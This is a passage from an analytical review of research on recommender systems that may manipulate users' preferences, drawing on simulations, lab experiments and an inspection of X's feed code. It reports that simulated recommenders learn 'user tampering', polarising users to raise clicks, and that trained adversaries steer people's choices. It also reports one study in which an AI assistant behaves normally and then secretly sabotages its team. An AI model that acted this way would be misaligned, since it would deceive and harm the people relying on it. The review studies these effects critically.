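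Over 20 trials, the loop raised accuracy faster, and users' interests changed sooner, faster and further than without it. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At low accuracy the loop produced less change than plain training, and it produced more only above 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the shift. This complicates the idea of an ignorant optimiser, because the recommender had to be good at predicting its ten types of user. It was therefore an explicit model of people, in the narrow sense that applies to any click predictor. But it was the outer loop that favoured changing the users, and it used only 20 accuracy scores.

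### Probing, polarising and harvesting

A reinforcement learner with a long horizon can learn to change its users without an outer loop. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a policy of changing users' opinions or preferences because doing so increases later engagement.

Their definition of tampering starts from a causal diagram. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden interests, separate from the recorded behaviour. Recommendations can change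 those interests, which in turn affect the reward, so the recommender could learn to tamper with them.

A recommender has learned to exploit user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations changed nobody's preferences. This turns the counterfactual question about Russell's argument into a definition that an experimenter could apply. The definition doesn't distinguish harm from benefit, so a music service that plays difficult records early because listeners who come to like them stay longer would also meet it. Since one differing recommendation is enough, an experimenter would have to train the system many times in both worlds to rule out differences due to chance.

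Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users are a strong and a moderate left-winger, a centrist, and two right-wingers who mirror the left-wing pair. The strong left-winger, for example, initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of centrist and right-wing items. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent, while the centrist's click rates stay the same throughout.

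The recommender used Q-learning, and clicks were its only reward. It received six numbers: how many items from each source it had shown, and how many of those the user had clicked on. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist items. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist user what that user already liked. The same sequence appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

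If preferences had been fixed, the recommender would have had no reason to keep showing right-wing items to a user it had already identified as left-wing. Suppose instead that seven right-wing items raise the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing item from 40 per cent to the maximum of 75. Showing those seven items loses about 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 clicks, but the next 15 left-wing items bring 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 more clicks than they would have before.

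A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best average so far, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training led to the tampering policy even though a policy not aimed at tampering earned similar rewards. But the crude policy also polarised partisan users, because on average more than three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposing side, and each of those had a polarising effect. The comparison therefore does not establish how much reward a recommender could have earned without changing anyone.

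This recommender had no explicit model of people, but it learned a considerable implicit one. The six counts can take about 1.9 million combinations, and training attached values to these combinations that led the recommender to treat left-wing and right-wing users in opposite ways. It was not told to manipulate anyone. In contrast, the thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gave its learners incentives designed to encourage manipulation. Its stated aim was to highlight manipulation as a possible future use, rather than to prove that it happens now.

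### Long and short horizons compared

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one on the same simulated users. They represent a user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more to the user the more closely its direction matches. Preferences change according to a rule from economics, in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient given what they expect to see, but also give weight to their current tastes. For example, if a feed is full of football, it becomes convenient to like football.

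All users started near 130 degrees on the circle. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random in two other regions, so a recommender could get more engagement there. This assumption is close to Russell's original premise that predictable users are more profitable.

The long-horizon recommender moved users strongly away from where they began and gathered them in one region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same way but less far. Carroll and colleagues then also valued the items users had chosen by the users' initial preferences and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items.

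| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, so it would have looked like the better service on engagement alone. But the items chosen under it had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences.

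Neither of these alternative valuations settles whether the users were worse off. Random items are also a poor stand-in for life without a recommender, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they are an approximation. The experiment does isolate the effect of the horizon. With users and items held constant, optimising for the long term moved preferences further, but some of the movement also occurred without long-term optimisation.

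### Four remedies

Making every recommender myopic is the simplest precaution, and it would be enough in the example at the start of this section. But an outer loop can restore the incentive to change users, and even the myopic recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained changed its users.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to deal with outer loops. It rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, which for a platform would mean separate groups of users. If a learner acts for later benefit in one group, the next learner receives that benefit. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour nearly to the level of plain learners, though in one setting, with ten learners and a loop that ran every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. In the news simulation, it did not significantly reduce the drift, because the groups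 of users had become different and what worked for one no longer suited another.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change what the learner is rewarded for. In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river to get past. Farquhar and colleagues instead score each action as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent has done to them. Pushing the person then earns nothing extra, so the agent goes the long way. The agent will still take the short way if the person ends up in the river by accident, because the method only removes its incentive to push them in.

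For a recommender, the equivalent is to score its choices using the preferences a user would have had under some default, such as random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of this in Krueger's news simulation. All three slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Users in that simulation always become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed them somewhat. Context swapping slowed the change at first but ended up increasing it, because swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders showed each user the same topics repeatedly.

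The method therefore protects users only if their preferences are stable, meaning that a recommender with no incentive to change them is unlikely to change them harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. They also say the method would fail if the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, also radicalises them.

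Carroll and colleagues penalise preference change itself, whatever the reason for it. They reward a recommender for engagement, but also for showing items that suit the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have had with random items. As the table shows, the penalised long-horizon recommender did much better on both measures. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, below even the plain myopic recommender's score. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop of about 30 per cent as slight. A company that cares about engagement would have little reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

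The penalty also requires a much better model of users than tampering does. Calculating it means estimating each user's preferences and how they would have developed under a different recommender. To do this, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, and they had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives similarly need a causal diagram, some observation of users' preferences and usually a way to simulate them.

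A model of users built to protect them can also be used to train a recommender that harms them. Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised long-horizon recommender entirely on their learned model of users, then tested it on the "real" simulated users. Its engagement was 6.40, higher than the myopic recommender's. Judged by users' initial preferences, the chosen items had a value of −1.24, even lower than for the recommender trained on the users directly. Russell's worry that knowledge of human psychology would make these systems more effective therefore applies to the user model that this remedy needs.

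### Malleability by assumption

The main objection to all three simulations is that their designers wrote into the code that exposure would change users' preferences, by how much, and that the change would bring more clicks. The learner then found that it could get more clicks by changing preferences. This shows that ordinary algorithms are good at finding such opportunities, but not that real people's preferences change this way.

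The researchers concede most of this. Krueger and colleagues say the shift in their news simulation is built in, and call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". Kasirzadeh and Evans call their account of polarisation greatly simplified and say their study contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this.

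The result depends heavily on the size of the assumed effect. In the example with the unattractive items, changing the user increases total clicks only if the number of recommendations exceeds 3(r − 0.10) / (r − 0.30), where r is the click rate after the change.

| Click rate after the change | Recommendations needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 35% | 15 |
| 31% | 63 |
| 30.1% | 603 |

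A heavy user of a short-video app might see 603 items in a few days, so even a tiny lasting effect on the user could in principle be worth producing. But with an effect that small, Freitas-Groff's doubts about noise and delayed rewards apply. The simulations avoid these doubts by using large effects and short sessions.

The simulations also make different assumptions about how recommendations change people's preferences. In Krueger's news simulation, showing users a topic always makes them like it more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing partisans the other side's articles makes them more attached to their own. Each rule has some psychological research behind it, and each may hold for some people. But a harmful strategy learned under one rule could fail or backfire under the other. For example, a recommender that learned to polarise left-wing users by showing them right-wing articles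 would, in Krueger's simulation, make them like right-wing articles more. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of recommender simulations, argues that the variety of approaches and the lack of transparency about methods make results hard to interpret, generalise or replicate.

Simulated users are also passive, whereas some real users try to steer the recommender. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed forty people and found that they changed how they interacted with a recommender to get the recommendations they wanted. The simulations are built on the assumption that clicks follow preferences, which fails when a user skips a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. Such steering might protect people, or it might only make the system's data noisier.

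One response is to fit simulated users to real ones, as recent work has begun to do. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, reports that most existing user simulators build their profiles from real interaction data, and it treats the match with real behaviour as critical. But these simulators are used mostly for commercial purposes. *Mirroring Users* (2025) fine-tunes a simulator on real users' feedback and tests whether its artificial feedback makes a film or game recommender more accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), a long-horizon recommender learns in KuaiSim, a simulator based on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Those logs are unusually suitable for studying cause and effect because Kuaishou had inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds. But the study measures the recommender's performance over a session, not changes in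 users' tastes. It also reports that simulated clicks varied little from one user to another, so the simulator would be poorly suited to finding a strategy that depends on telling users apart.

Fitting a simulator to clicks would not fully answer the objection. A log records what people did under the recommender they had, not their preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues used artificial users because only then could they check the estimated preferences against the true ones. A simulator can reproduce a log closely and still wrongly predict what the same people would do under a recommender that learns to change them.

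### Similar faults without a learned strategy

Simulations can also test whether the damage requires a recommender that learns. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by a large language model with a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. The users could post about the news, repost each other's posts and follow each other, but no part of the platform learned from their behaviour.

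After 10,000 steps, the network had divided along party lines. Its average score over five runs was −0.84, on a scale where −1 means people follow only their own side and 0 means an even mix. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 per cent of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, but their basic platform filled half of each user's feed with highly reposted posts by strangers, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. The other half came from accounts the user followed. A version that replaced the strangers' posts with posts in chronological order gives better evidence. Attention became much more equal in that version, and the most popular user's following fell,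 on average, from about 203 to 56. However, the partisan division did not lessen, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger.

In this simulation, ranking by engagement explains much of the inequality but is not necessary for the partisan division. Researchers who find a divided network on a real platform therefore can't infer from that alone that a recommender produced the division, let alone that it learned to produce it.

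The study is weaker evidence on whether recommenders change what people want, because it measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether anyone's opinions changed. Its users are also language models, trained on a great deal of writing about how American partisans behave, so a model playing a Republican may be reproducing a stereotype when it follows other Republicans. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) separates a simulation into parts, so that researchers can examine such results by changing what the artificial users see while keeping everything else the same. As a test case, it reproduces an existing echo-chamber simulation and then varies the feed. Its hypothesis is that showing users opposing views should weaken polarisation, the reverse of the rule that let Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender gain from tampering.

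## Laboratory experiments: steering people's choices with simple procedures

Laboratory experiments use real people or animals, whereas in the simulations programmers decided in advance how users would respond to what they saw. Some procedures that change behaviour in these experiments are much simpler than any recommender.

### When the subject does the learning

In the 1930s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner built a box in which a rat could press a lever to release a pellet of food. A hungry rat presses the lever by accident, gets food, and then presses it more and more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal repeats it.

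A reinforcement schedule is the rule that connects presses to pellets. On a ratio schedule, food depends on how many times the rat has pressed. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available after a certain time. Either kind can be fixed or variable. A slot machine uses a variable ratio schedule because it pays out after an unpredictable number of plays.

Animals on variable ratio schedules respond quickly and keep responding for a long time after the rewards stop. They persist partly because, when rewards are unpredictable, it takes many more failures to give good evidence that the food has run out. If every tenth lever press has always brought food, ten presses without any are a clear sign of change. But if each press has a one-in-ten chance of bringing food, the next ten presses will all fail 35 per cent of the time, and the next 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

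The dispenser has no model of the rat, keeps no record of what has worked, and doesn't optimise anything. Only the rat learns. So a machine can change an animal's behaviour without containing any information about the animal, which is the part of Russell's argument that sounds least plausible. But the experiment doesn't show that a machine would find an effective schedule by itself, because Skinner chose the lever, the food and the schedule, and he knew that hungry rats want food.

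### Two options with equal rewards

The neuroscientists Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, set up a competition to find out how far the timing of rewards alone can bias people's choices. A participant chooses between two options on a screen 100 times, and learns after each choice whether it won a reward. Entrants try to get participants to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. They decide on which trials each option will carry a reward, but must give each option exactly 25 rewards. Participants miss any reward on the option they didn't choose, and never find out about it. The bias is the percentage of choices that go to the target, so 50 per cent means no effect.

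Without the equal-rewards rule, an entrant would put every reward on the target. Under the rule, an entrant could follow intuition and put the target's rewards at the beginning, to make a good first impression, and the other option's at the end. Another approach is to build a quantitative model of how people learn and search for the schedule that works best on the model. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so the search depends on the model.

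Dan and Loewenstein first compared fixed and adaptive reward schedules on simulated participants who learned by Q-learning. A fixed schedule is the same for everyone, while an adaptive one sets the next rewards according to the participant's choices so far. Q-learning was used to train recommenders in the previous section, but here it models the person. CATIE is an alternative model of how people choose.

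| Schedule | Bias in simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|
| Fixed, target's rewards first | 55% |
| Fixed, optimised for Q-learning | 64% |
| Fixed, optimised for CATIE | 53% |
| Adaptive, optimised for Q-learning | 70% |
| Adaptive, optimised for CATIE | 52% |

An accurate model was worth 9 to 15 percentage points more than the intuitive schedule. A wrong model did slightly worse than intuition.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker faced one schedule and earned 40 cents plus a cent per reward. The winning entry was RaCaS, a hand-written adaptive rule that its designers describe in Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The 262 workers assigned to it chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, more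 often than with any other entry in either track of the competition.

RaCaS is based on a hunch that people like patterns. At first it rewards every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and towards the end the rewards become more frequent again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern pauses until they return to the target. RaCaS must also assign 25 rewards to the other option. It puts many of them on trials where the target is due to give a reward, because a participant who expects that reward is unlikely to switch, and it leaves the rest until the final trials.

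A schedule designed by intuition also did well among the fixed schedules. *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's own account, reports that their best fixed schedule achieved a bias of roughly 64 per cent, not significantly different from that of the track's winner. The team's schedule put the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others. It was the same for everyone and didn't respond to their choices, yet it exceeded chance by about 14 percentage points, compared with 20 for RaCaS. The designs differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how much adapting to the individual added, but it suggests that people are similar enough in this task for a single schedule to steer most of them.

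Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think their win suggests that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete, because regularity has no value in such models. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of regularity. RaCaS hid the other option's rewards so effectively that a larger share of participants' clicks on the target were rewarded. An ordinary reward learner would therefore have come to prefer the target too. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or an aversion to risk.

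### Where the knowledge came from

While it runs, RaCaS tracks the trial number, the rewards it has left and the participant's choices. It has no component that predicts what the participant will do. The program can be this simple because its designers watched people, developed a theory of how they behave and built it into the rule beforehand. *Behind RaCaS* recounts that colleagues who tried the team's fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team based the new rule on that feeling and refined it through further tests.

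The competition's organisers also used a simple optimiser, called successive rejects, to find the best schedules without wasting participants. It assigns more people to the schedules that have done best so far. It needs only each schedule's average bias, so it has no model of people in any useful sense. A company's outer loop works in much the same way.

Such a comparison needs fairly few people. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies that individual biases had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the average biases of two schedules differ by 5 points, an experimenter needs about 93 people on each schedule for that difference to equal two standard errors. A 1-point difference requires about 2,300 people on each, which a large platform could easily supply. However, successive rejects can only choose among the schedules it receives, and people designed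 the schedules in this competition.

### Adversaries that practise on a model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a machine design the strategy for the same choice task, with 100 trials and 25 rewards for each option. They used reinforcement learning to train a program, the adversary, to steer people towards the target.

The researchers first built a "learner model", a neural network that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They trained it on published records of 484 people who had done the task with no adversary. They then froze the learner model and trained the adversary on it, rewarding the adversary each time the simulated person chose the target. In the experiment, the learner model received each participant's choices and updated its internal summary of that participant. The adversary used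 this summary to set the next rewards.

The adversary achieved an average bias of 70 per cent when tested on 157 people, compared with 76.4 per cent against the learner model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because the people in the experiment differed from those in the training data. The adversary may also have learned to exploit errors in the model that real people do not make.

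Simulations showed that the adversary put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. The designers of RaCaS arrived at the same strategy by intuition. The adversary found it by trial and error, with no concept of a person or a pattern, but it was trained on a detailed, explicit model of how people choose.

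Dezfouli and colleagues also applied the method to a task that measures how well people can withhold a response and to a social exchange game. In both, the adversaries moved people's behaviour towards the chosen target. In the exchange game, they also trained an adversary to bring about a fair outcome, so the method can serve benign ends too.

These experiments show what a system can do with a model of people, although they are sometimes taken as support for Russell's ignorant optimiser. Dezfouli and colleagues write that an adversary could in principle learn from people directly, but they rejected this as unfeasible because people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of examples. They trained the adversary on the learner model instead.

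A platform needs a model of people less than a laboratory does, because it can experiment on an enormous number of them. But its records of past behaviour are also the data it would need to build one. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that their method works wherever enough ordinary data already exist. A company could therefore train an adversary on its logs before exposing any users to it.

The adversary's 70 per cent and RaCaS's 69.8 come from different participants in separate experiments, so their similarity does not show that the neural network added nothing. A fair test would compare an adversary trained on a learner model with one trained directly on people, using new participants from the same group, and would record how many people each adversary needed. None of these studies included such a test.

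*Learning to Lie* (2025) compares two models of people that an AI assistant can use to plan attacks. Teams made decisions over 25 rounds with the assistant's help. The assistant behaved normally for the first ten rounds, then tried to damage the team's performance for the remaining 15. It planned its attacks on 12 teams using a cognitive model, which draws on an existing psychological account of how people make decisions, and its attacks on the other 13 using a model learned from data. Average scores in both groups fell below the level projected from the first ten rounds, but only the data-driven attack had a statistically significant effect, and it did significantly more damage than the other. With only 25 teams, it is uncertain how much more damage it did. The result fits the view that a better model of people makes an attacker more effective, but the experiment did not include an attacker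 without any model.

### Likes as rewards

Social media users also reward each other with likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) asked whether users post for likes much as a rat presses a lever for food. A rat that gets food at a higher rate presses faster, because it misses more food with each moment of delay. If likes work in the same way, users should post sooner when their recent posts have received more likes.

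Their model treats the gap between posts as a compromise between two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. In a simple version, if τ is the gap, the effort costs C/τ and the waiting costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate of reward. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C / R̄)

so a fourfold increase in the rate of reward halves the best gap. A user doesn't need to calculate this. In the model, each user simply adjusts the gap after every post, depending on whether the likes exceeded or fell short of what they had come to expect.

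Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70 per cent of the Instagram users. The gap between Instagram posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated rate of reward was high. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent.

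These results are observational. Likes helped to predict when people would post next, even after allowing for the timing of their earlier posts, but something else could have affected both likes and posting. Someone on holiday, for example, may take better photographs, which get more likes, and also post more often.

To address this problem, the study's researchers gave 176 participants 25 minutes on an imitation social network, where they could post humorous images as often as they wanted. The likes appeared to come from other users, but their number was random. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

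So a random number generator changed how often people posted, although it optimised nothing and had no information about them. The change was small, and the experiment did not measure harm. Lindström and colleagues mention other researchers' argument that likes also encourage expressions of moral outrage, and they suggest that reward learning is a plausible mechanism. Their experiment did not test whether likes change what people write.

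This result is relevant to the US politicians in the first section who became less civil because uncivil posts drew attention. A ranking rule determines how many people see a post, and so affects how many likes it can get. Writers could therefore learn what to write even if the rule never changes. The experiment supports one step in this process, the effect of likes on behaviour.

In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 2,696 users of Twitter, now X. They developed their analysis on 1,138 users and registered it before applying it to the other 1,558. A model that combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's usual rate, fitted the data better than either reward learning alone or the earlier model. People who posted more often relied more on habit. In a supplementary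 analysis, they also reacted less when a post got fewer likes than expected.

If this is right, the people who write most are among the least responsive to likes from one post to the next. Likes may still have influenced them considerably, since a habit can persist long after the rewards that formed it. The data are observational, so they can't show whether this happened. The study also found no significant relationship between users' reliance on habit and their wellbeing.

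### From the laboratory to a feed

The harm to participants in the choice task was tiny. Those under RaCaS who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average and the others earned 24.6, a difference worth 3.4 cents, so people had hardly any reason to check whether the pattern was costing them money.

The two options also had no meaning outside the task. Getting someone to click on one square twice as often as an identical one is much easier than changing how they vote, because voters have existing opinions, friends who argue with them and other sources of information. The participants wanted to earn rewards throughout, and the schedule gave them misleading evidence about how to do it. Russell claims that recommenders change what people want, but these experiments did not measure that or check whether the bias lasted beyond the 100 trials.

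Evidence on "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, gives another reason for caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies that found an average effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency to publish only positive results. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations, but a large effect in a controlled task may shrink greatly when people have other things to attend to.

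In some respects, however, the laboratory task is harder than a platform's would be. The competition required entrants to reward both options equally and gave them 100 choices to work with. A feed can give one kind of post all the attention, and may have thousands of choices a month from the same person. But a platform's users can leave or complain about what they see. Which of these differences matters most depends partly on what deployed recommenders record about their users and what designers set them to maximise.

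## Inspection: what deployed recommenders represent about people

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for the system that fills its main feed, so outsiders can check part of Russell's description against a real platform. Russell said that a feed algorithm represents a person as a history of clicks. This fairly describes the input to X's system, but training extracts a good deal more from that history than a list of clicks suggests, and X's engineers built the system specifically to predict what each person will do.

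### How X fills a feed

X (2026) describes the system as it stood in May 2026. When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system first fetches their recent activity, the accounts and topics they follow, and other details. It then gathers candidate posts by taking recent ones from accounts the user follows and searching everyone else's posts for the rest.

The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from behaviour, that place similar users or items near each other. One neural network turns the user's details and history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

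After filters have removed duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts, a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) ranks what is left. For each post it estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The post's score is

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

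where actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the posts with the highest scores.

X's description gives this formula but not the weights, which can reverse the ranking of two posts. Suppose the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will like post A and a 1 per cent chance that they will reply to it, while for post B the chances are 4 per cent for a like and 6 per cent for a reply. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 5, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.34. If a reply counts for only 0.5, A scores 0.105 and B scores 0.07. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the lower weight on replies puts the more argued-over post below the more liked one.

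X says that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", so the transformer has to work out what is relevant from users' past activity. X calls the transformer "Grok-based", after xAI's chatbot. According to the documentation for *Phoenix*, the part of the system that retrieves and ranks posts, engineers took the architecture from Grok-1 and gave it different inputs, which are learned codes for users, posts, authors and past actions. The label therefore doesn't imply that the chatbot's knowledge of the world guides the ranking. Separate programs classify posts, for example to detect spam.

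The ranker is therefore an explicit model of people. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's reading of the release, Aras also finds guesses about the viewer in the code alongside judgements about posts. But the ranker models only people's behaviour over the next few moments, and none of its 15 predictions concerns what the user will want next month. It also scores each candidate post independently, so it doesn't compose a sequence of posts.

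One of the predicted actions, following an author, does have lasting consequences, because that author's posts join the pool of candidates for later visits. If X gives following a large positive weight, the feed will favour posts that change what the user sees in future, even though the transformer predicts only a tap on a button. In that case, X's staff made the long-term judgement when they chose the weight.

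### Political positions from shared links

None of the 15 actions mentions politics. But *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on ranking and social division, describes embeddings as characterising people's past behaviour and, by implication, their opinions and worldview. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti tested this in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (2026) by training their own recommender, so that they could examine the whole system. The study extends an earlier conference paper, *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems*.

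The data consisted of about 23.5 million tweets in which nearly 40,000 French users had shared links to websites. The recommender learned to predict which sites each user would share. It received only the number of times each user had shared each site, with no political labels, text or personal details.

They used matrix factorisation, a common method that gives every user and every site a short list of numbers. It predicts how often a user will share a site by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose each list has two numbers. One user has (2, 0) and another has (0, 2), while a left-wing site has (3, 0), a right-wing site has (0, 3) and a national newspaper has (1, 1). The method predicts that the first user will share the left-wing site 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6 times, the newspaper twice and the right-wing site never. Training begins with arbitrary numbers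 and adjusts them until the predictions fit the recorded sharing.

The first number comes to measure how left-wing something is without anyone programming it to. People who share one left-wing site tend to share others, so a number that tracks this helps predict many shares at once. The program has only 12 numbers for each user, so training favours patterns this useful.

In Faverjon and colleagues' test, 35 per cent of the recommender's top ten suggestions were sites the user had shared, according to data held back from training. Random guessing would get about 0.01 per cent. They checked the embedding for political information using existing estimates of each user's position on a left–right scale, based on which politicians the user followed. One of the 12 numbers tracked how left-wing a user was, and another tracked how right-wing. On average across the political scale, users' values for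 these two numbers differed from the overall mean by 0.59 and 0.94 standard deviations. The largest differences for age and gender on any of the 12 numbers were 0.16 and 0.14.

The positions of websites provided a further check. Cointet and other researchers had earlier sorted French news outlets into political groups based on which outlets linked to one another. Left-wing outlets were 1.77 standard deviations from the average on one of the two numbers, and "identitarian" outlets, on the nationalist right, were 1.18 standard deviations from the average on the other.

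All the users followed politicians, so they were more political than most people, and an embedding of a typical audience might represent politics less prominently. The experiment is still strong evidence that a recommender can learn to represent politics without being designed to. This one did so as a by-product of predicting shares, though it was very simple and was trained on a small part of what a platform records.

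### Reconstructing X's own embedding

In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) looked for the same information in X's actual system. They studied "Who to follow", which suggests accounts rather than posts. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France ran a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million of these suggestions.

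X has published how its system computes and compares users' embeddings, but not the embeddings themselves. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched for the positions in a 256-dimensional space that best explained the suggestions X had made and the accounts people followed. Given one account that X had suggested to a user and one that it had not, their reconstruction ranked the suggested account higher 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would do so half the time, so the reconstruction is informative but far from exact.

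They then looked for the direction in this space that best matched each of several traits.

| Trait | Correlation with best direction |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.89 |
| Hostility to elites | 0.86 |
| Interest in news | 0.85 |
| Popularity | 0.73 |
| Age | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.38 |

In a 256-dimensional space, some direction will correlate somewhat with any trait by chance. With political estimates for 8,249 of the accounts, chance alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.18.

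A more serious problem is that the political estimates came from which members of parliament people followed, and the reconstruction also relied heavily on who followed whom. It used about 4.4 million follows and only 110,000 pairs of users and suggested accounts. Two measurements that draw on the same follows will agree to some extent whatever X's system has learned. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge this dependence and reply that X's system also learns from follows, so it can learn political positions. That is a reasonable defence of the general conclusion, but the figure of 0.89 still looks too high. Faverjon and colleagues' experiment avoids most of this overlap because it trained on links and took political positions from follows, so the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

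Both concern older systems. X's current ranker is a transformer that learns from a much wider range of actions, so it has probably learned at least as much about politics as can be learned from a table of shared links.

### Information the system stores and information it uses

Finding a trait in an embedding shows that the information is there, but not that recommendations depend on it. A shop's database might reveal which customers are left-handed because they bought left-handed scissors, without this affecting what else the shop offers them. To find out whether a system uses some information, a researcher has to remove it and see what changes.

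Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed every direction with a detectable trace of left–right position, then computed 50 suggestions per user with and without the political information. Without it, the suggested accounts were more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation, while the topics they posted about hardly changed. Removing left–right position changed the suggestions more than removing any of the other traits they tried.

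Faverjon and colleagues weakened the two political numbers in their own recommender, and its recommendations became less varied. Left-wing and right-wing users had been getting a mixture of partisan sites and large mainstream outlets. After the change, only the mainstream outlets remained. Both recommenders used political information, but removing it had opposite effects on variety, probably because of what was left to recommend. Accuracy fell by between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the users' politics, with the largest drop for far-left users. Faverjon and colleagues call these losses marginal, but 0.11 is almost a third of the average accuracy of 0.35.

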